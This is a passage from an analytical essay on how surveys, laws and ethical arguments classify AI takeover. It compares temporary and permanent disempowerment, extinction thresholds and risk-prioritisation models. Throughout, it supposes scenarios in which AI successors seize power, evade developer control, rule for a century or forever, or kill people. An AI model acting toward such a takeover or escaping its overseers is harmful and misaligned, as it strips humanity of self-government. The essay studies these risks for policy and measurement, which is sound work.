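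The cornucopia scenario in Growiec and Prettner's economic model is harder to classify. The AI makes the most important decisions for ever and humans can't interfere. That looks like permanent disempowerment, yet it is the best outcome they describe. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment existential only if it severely curtails humanity's potential, and they accept that this involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter. Cornucopia could therefore count as an existential catastrophe if self-government is a large part of a good future, but not if only welfare matters.

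The fifth case counts as extinction, but the scheme doesn't settle whether it is an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as existential because they assume that humanity's prospects disappear with the species. They say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects has to define what continuity with humanity requires and change the classification to match. The successors might have to share our memories, our values or only our capacity to live well, and different machines would meet each requirement.

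The table shows whether each case counts as an existential catastrophe, judged by the value actually lost. The gradual scenarios share a row, and the entry for the economic model covers the case in which the AI stops working.

| Scenario | How long it lasts | Who remains | Existential? | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's em era | A year or two, or about 2,000 years to a typical em | Ems, and humans living on their investments | No | The ems leave power permanently to heirs with worthless aims |
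| A shriek that ends | 100 years | Humans able to rebuild | No | The ruler has killed everyone or used up what they need |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, if humans recover | Decades or centuries, with no clear start | Humans, at first with little influence | No | Humans have no realistic way back, and most of the future's value depended on their having one |
| Growiec and Prettner's AI that stops working | Until the AI stops | Humans who depended on it | No, if they rebuild | They stay at a small fraction of their former value flow |
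| Successors flourish after human extinction | Until the successors begin to live well | Successors only | No, if they can feel and begin within 500,000 years | Only *Homo sapiens* counts |

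## What surveys, laws and priorities do with the distinction

People who answer a survey about AI risk, or apply a law to it, have to use the wording they are given. Few of these wordings match any of the philosophers' definitions, and some cover a takeover that ends after 100 years while others do not.

### Survey questions

In the best-known survey question, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The base case doesn't count, however severe the century is, because the disempowerment isn't permanent in the way extinction is.

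*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The first version covered outcomes caused by "future AI advances", and might include a permanent merger that everybody freely chose. The second excluded such a merger because it covered only outcomes caused by human inability to control AI. The third added a limit of 100 years to the first. Depending on the version, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance above 10 per cent.

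AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. On the general version of the question, the median rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1 and 25 per cent, so researchers disagree widely. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues it recruited from.

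Even a correct answer to this question would differ from the probability of a takeover. Suppose a researcher thinks that a takeover is 20 per cent likely and that 40 per cent of takeovers would end. The correct answer is then 12 per cent, because only takeovers that never end count. But suppose also that everyone assesses a new takeover as 60 per cent likely to last for ever, and that permanent rule is worthless. Every takeover then removes about 60 per cent of the future's expected value when it begins. This exceeds the 50 per cent threshold in the expected-value definition, so every takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, and the probability of one is 20 per cent.

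The question also doesn't cover whether disempowerment would be bad. A commenter on the forum post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* points out that some apparently inconsistent answers make sense if some respondents think severe disempowerment would be good. Someone who expects a benevolent AI to govern forever could answer this question with a high probability and still expect an excellent future.

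The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and tournaments, counts deaths instead. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the institute's earlier tournament, in which a catastrophe had to kill that share of people within five years and "extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000. If a takeover left 4,000 humans alive, it would count as extinction even if their descendants later repopulated the Earth. A takeover that killed nobody would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction, even if it never ended.

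Other surveys word the outcome differently. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports, while other respondents thought the evidence for it very weak. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using a much lower threshold, with "more than 1 million deaths or more than USD 100B in financial loss" as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts thought 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome within five years if AI development continued as usual.

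### Legal definitions

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress ordered an expert assessment of the worst dangers to humanity. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* quotes the Act's definitions. An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and a global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". "Set back" describes the base case well, so the risk of such a takeover is a global catastrophic risk in law. The risk of a permanent takeover that some humans survive falls in the same category, because the Act defines existential risk only by extinction.

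An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2022) called for "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk". If the experts combined the two in one figure, readers couldn't tell how much was the risk of a setback and how much was the risk of extinction.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, sets a far lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than a billion dollars of lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. Successors who seized a large company might meet this test on the first day, however long their rule lasted. The definition might never apply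 if people lost their influence through thousands of small decisions, with no single incident causing that much harm.

The table applies these wordings to three takeovers. In the middle one, the successors kill a billion people at the start.

| Wording | Nobody killed, recovery in year 100 | A billion killed, recovery in year 100 | Nobody killed, rule never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No | No | Yes |
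| Forecasting Research Institute: at least 10% of people die | No | Yes | No |
| Extinction, in the 2022 Act or the forecasting tournament | No | No | No |
| Global catastrophic risk in the 2022 Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A million deaths or $100 billion lost | If the financial loss is large enough | Yes | If the financial loss is large enough |
| California's law | If one incident costs enough property | Yes, if one incident kills more than 50 of them | If one incident costs enough property |

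### Why the probabilities can't be compared

The same person can give very different answers to these questions without changing her beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI takeover has four possible results, which are extinction (2 per cent likely), permanent rule without killing (5 per cent), temporary rule without killing (8 per cent), and temporary rule after the deaths of a billion people (3 per cent). She should answer 2 per cent if the question is about extinction, 5 per cent if it is about the death of a tenth of humanity, 7 per cent if it uses the AI Impacts wording, and 18 per cent if it is about a takeover of any length. If four articles each reported one of these answers, they would seem to come from people who disagree about the risk.

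Converting one of these figures into another requires knowing how the forecaster divides the probability among the four outcomes. We also can't tell from the size of a catastrophe whether it is permanent, since her deadliest outcome apart from extinction is temporary and her permanent regime kills nobody.

Survey results are hard to compare even when the wordings are nearly the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event that used a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, against 5 per cent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and more than two years of AI progress separated the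 surveys. With so many differences, the gap is weak evidence of how the change of wording alone affected the answers.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and his co-author object to such figures altogether. They argue that no validated method supports the figures, and that officials who restrict people's freedom have to be able to explain their reasons. Wording the questions better wouldn't answer this objection, but it would let people see whether two guesses are about the same event. Even a well-founded estimate is hard to use if the question is vague.

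### What the public thinks

The case for prioritising existential risk rests partly on Parfit's claim that the loss of the last survivors matters more than the deaths of nearly everyone else. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people agree. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Those who chose the last two found extinction "uniquely bad".

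Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. The first was the plain question. Two others reduced the emphasis on human deaths by making the victims zebras, or by having the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. A fourth reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, survivors and their descendants had a very long future without war, crime or depression. They repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the first and last with 196 Oxford students.

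| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-run future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Long and excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad among those who gave the expected ranking. All differences from the plain question are statistically significant except for sterilisation in the US. The pattern remains when no one in the British sample is excluded, with shares of 19 per cent for the plain question, 39 per cent for the reminder and 67 per cent for the excellent future.

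Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long-run future unless someone mentions it. They attribute the high figures in the last row to how good the future is in that version. But participants given that version were also told that humanity would recover after losing 80 per cent of its people, while those given the reminder were told only that recovery was possible, and the plain question didn't mention it. A participant who doubted that the survivors would ever rebuild had a good reason to find the first difference greater, even if they cared a lot about the distant future. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a better future from the effect of certain recovery, which is what makes the base case temporary.

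In a final study, 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause answered either the plain question or the one about an excellent future. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent of those asked the plain question and 95 per cent of those asked about an excellent future found extinction uniquely bad. Unlike most of the public, they evidently already had a view of the future in mind.

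The original team ran the replications. A later paper that shares an author, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), examines how much priority people give to preventing extinction but doesn't repeat the three-way comparison. About two thirds of its US and Chinese participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Among Americans asked about extinction by itself, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But another group, asked to rank it among eight issues, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

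The belief that extinction is unlikely doesn't fully explain this low ranking. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent in the US and 15 per cent in China. Participants were also asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, and the median answers were 30 per cent in the US and 40 per cent in China. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median answer for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but didn't lead participants to give extinction more priority over other issues. Training in expected value didn't change their priorities either.

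Both papers are about extinction, and neither covers domination by successors. Someone might consider the deaths of 80 per cent of humanity nearly as bad as extinction and still consider a bloodless century under AI rule much less serious, or much more humiliating.

### Whether permanent losses should come first

Bostrom argues for putting permanent losses first because even slightly reducing the chance of losing a long future is worth more than preventing a bad century.

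Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), object that this case builds one unrepresentative moral outlook into the study of disasters. They call it the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and they want the public to have more say in what gets done. They also worry that people who believe everything is at stake will support dangerous remedies, such as emergency powers. This is a serious concern for takeovers, because a government that acquires total surveillance to stop the successors could itself become the permanent regime.

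A defender can reply that a theory can be right even if few people hold it, and that many who reject utilitarianism also want humanity to have a future. The evidence on public opinion supports both sides. Most people didn't share the specialists' judgement when asked the plain question, which supports Cremer and Kemp, but most did when Schubert and colleagues described a good future. Democratic control gives a reason to describe the long-run consequences to people before asking them, though it doesn't settle which of these answers should guide policy.

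Thorstad's objection accepts the value of the future and questions the arithmetic. In his simplest model, every century is worth v if humanity survives it, and the chance of extinction is r in each century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) / r

If people eliminate extinction risk for this century only, the expected value of the future rises to v / r. The gain is v, the value of a single century, however high r is. If each century is worth 100 units and carries a 20 per cent risk, the future has an expected value of 400 units, and making this century safe raises it to 500. On the same assumptions, a takeover that is certain to end after 100 years would reduce the expected value by 80 units, because the lost century had an 80 per cent chance of happening. Preventing the takeover is therefore worth nearly as much as removing all of this century's extinction risk.

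The usual reply is that the danger is concentrated in a short "time of perils". If the risk falls to 0.01 per cent a century after this one, the future is worth 800,000 units, and eliminating this century's risk adds 200,000. The lost century still removes only 80. Thorstad accepts that a time of perils would restore the case for priority, but only if the risk falls soon and to a very low level, and he finds the arguments that it will unconvincing. Whether permanent losses should take priority therefore depends on a forecast about safety in later centuries as well as on ethics.

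Others give special weight to people now alive. They too have strong reasons to prevent extinction, since a 1 per cent chance of it this century means an expected 80 million deaths among today's eight billion people. But they have no reason to treat a permanent takeover as much worse than one that outlasts everybody they know. Giving present people only moderately more weight changes little, however. If a million-year future contains 100 trillion lives, each person now alive would have to count for about 12,500 future people before the present generation's interests equalled those of everyone to come. Someone who thinks we have no duty to bring future people into existence will reject that comparison on ethical grounds, even if they accept the numbers.

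### When the same precautions prevent both

Calling a temporary takeover "only a catastrophe" gives little reason to spend less on preventing it, because the usual precautions, such as testing AI systems or keeping the means to shut them down, are taken before anyone knows how long a takeover would last. Suppose that a takeover is 10 per cent likely, and that 60 per cent of takeovers end after a century, with a loss of 100 units each, while the rest never end and lose a million units each. The expected loss is 40,006 units, of which temporary takeovers account for six. A safeguard that stops a tenth of each kind saves about 4,000 units, however the temporary ones are classified.

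For anyone concerned mainly with people now alive, the advice is the same but the benefit is divided differently. Both kinds of takeover do those people the same harm in the first few decades, so 60 per cent of the benefit comes from stopping temporary takeovers, and planners who ignored these because they aren't existential would leave that share out.

The label matters more for measures that work after a takeover has begun. One programme might hide tools and records that raise the chance of recovery from 60 to 61 per cent. Another might shorten every temporary takeover from 100 years to 50. If the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, the first programme is worth about 1,000 units and the second only three. But the first programme helps nobody during the initial century, while the second could spare two generations from living under the successors. Planners who followed a rule that existential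 risks always come first would choose the first programme without counting those generations.

An agency could also neglect a disaster because its mandate covers only existential risk. Congress avoided this in 2022 by requiring an assessment of both global catastrophic and existential risk, according to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

### Alternatives to a yes-or-no label

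One alternative is to state the share of the future's expected value that an event destroys. This avoids a threshold at which a takeover that removes 51 per cent counts as an existential catastrophe but one that removes 49 per cent does not. It also shows that the base case is a real loss, though a small one. But a single percentage depends on assumptions that aren't visible in the figure, such as how long the future would have been and whose future counts. Officials might quote "0.01 per cent" without those assumptions, which would make it less informative than the word "catastrophe".

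Verbal scales can be ambiguous. AI Impacts asks researchers how likely AI's overall effect is to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", among other grades. It added more specific questions, including one about extinction, partly because respondents might have had less severe outcomes in mind. Those outcomes could easily include a century of AI rule.

The other alternative is to report deaths, loss of control and lasting loss separately. For the base case, the report would list no killings by the successors, 100 years of powerlessness for all of humanity, and no loss afterwards. If recovery was only 1 per cent likely at the start, a report written then would give the same account of the first century, but with a 99 per cent chance that the loss never ends. Readers could find the figure they need, whether they care most about the victims, self-government or the distant future. This is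 also close to the separation of facts from ethics that Cremer and Kemp want.

Separate reports don't determine which risk to tackle first, so somebody still has to weigh a death against a year without freedom or a small chance of permanent ruin. But the weighing is visible, and people can dispute it without disputing the forecasts. For most public purposes, that makes separate reports better than the label or a single percentage.

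The three parts also differ in how well anyone can check them. Forecasters can learn within a few years whether they were right about deaths and some losses of control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. But nobody can confirm a forecast of permanent disempowerment while the regime lasts.
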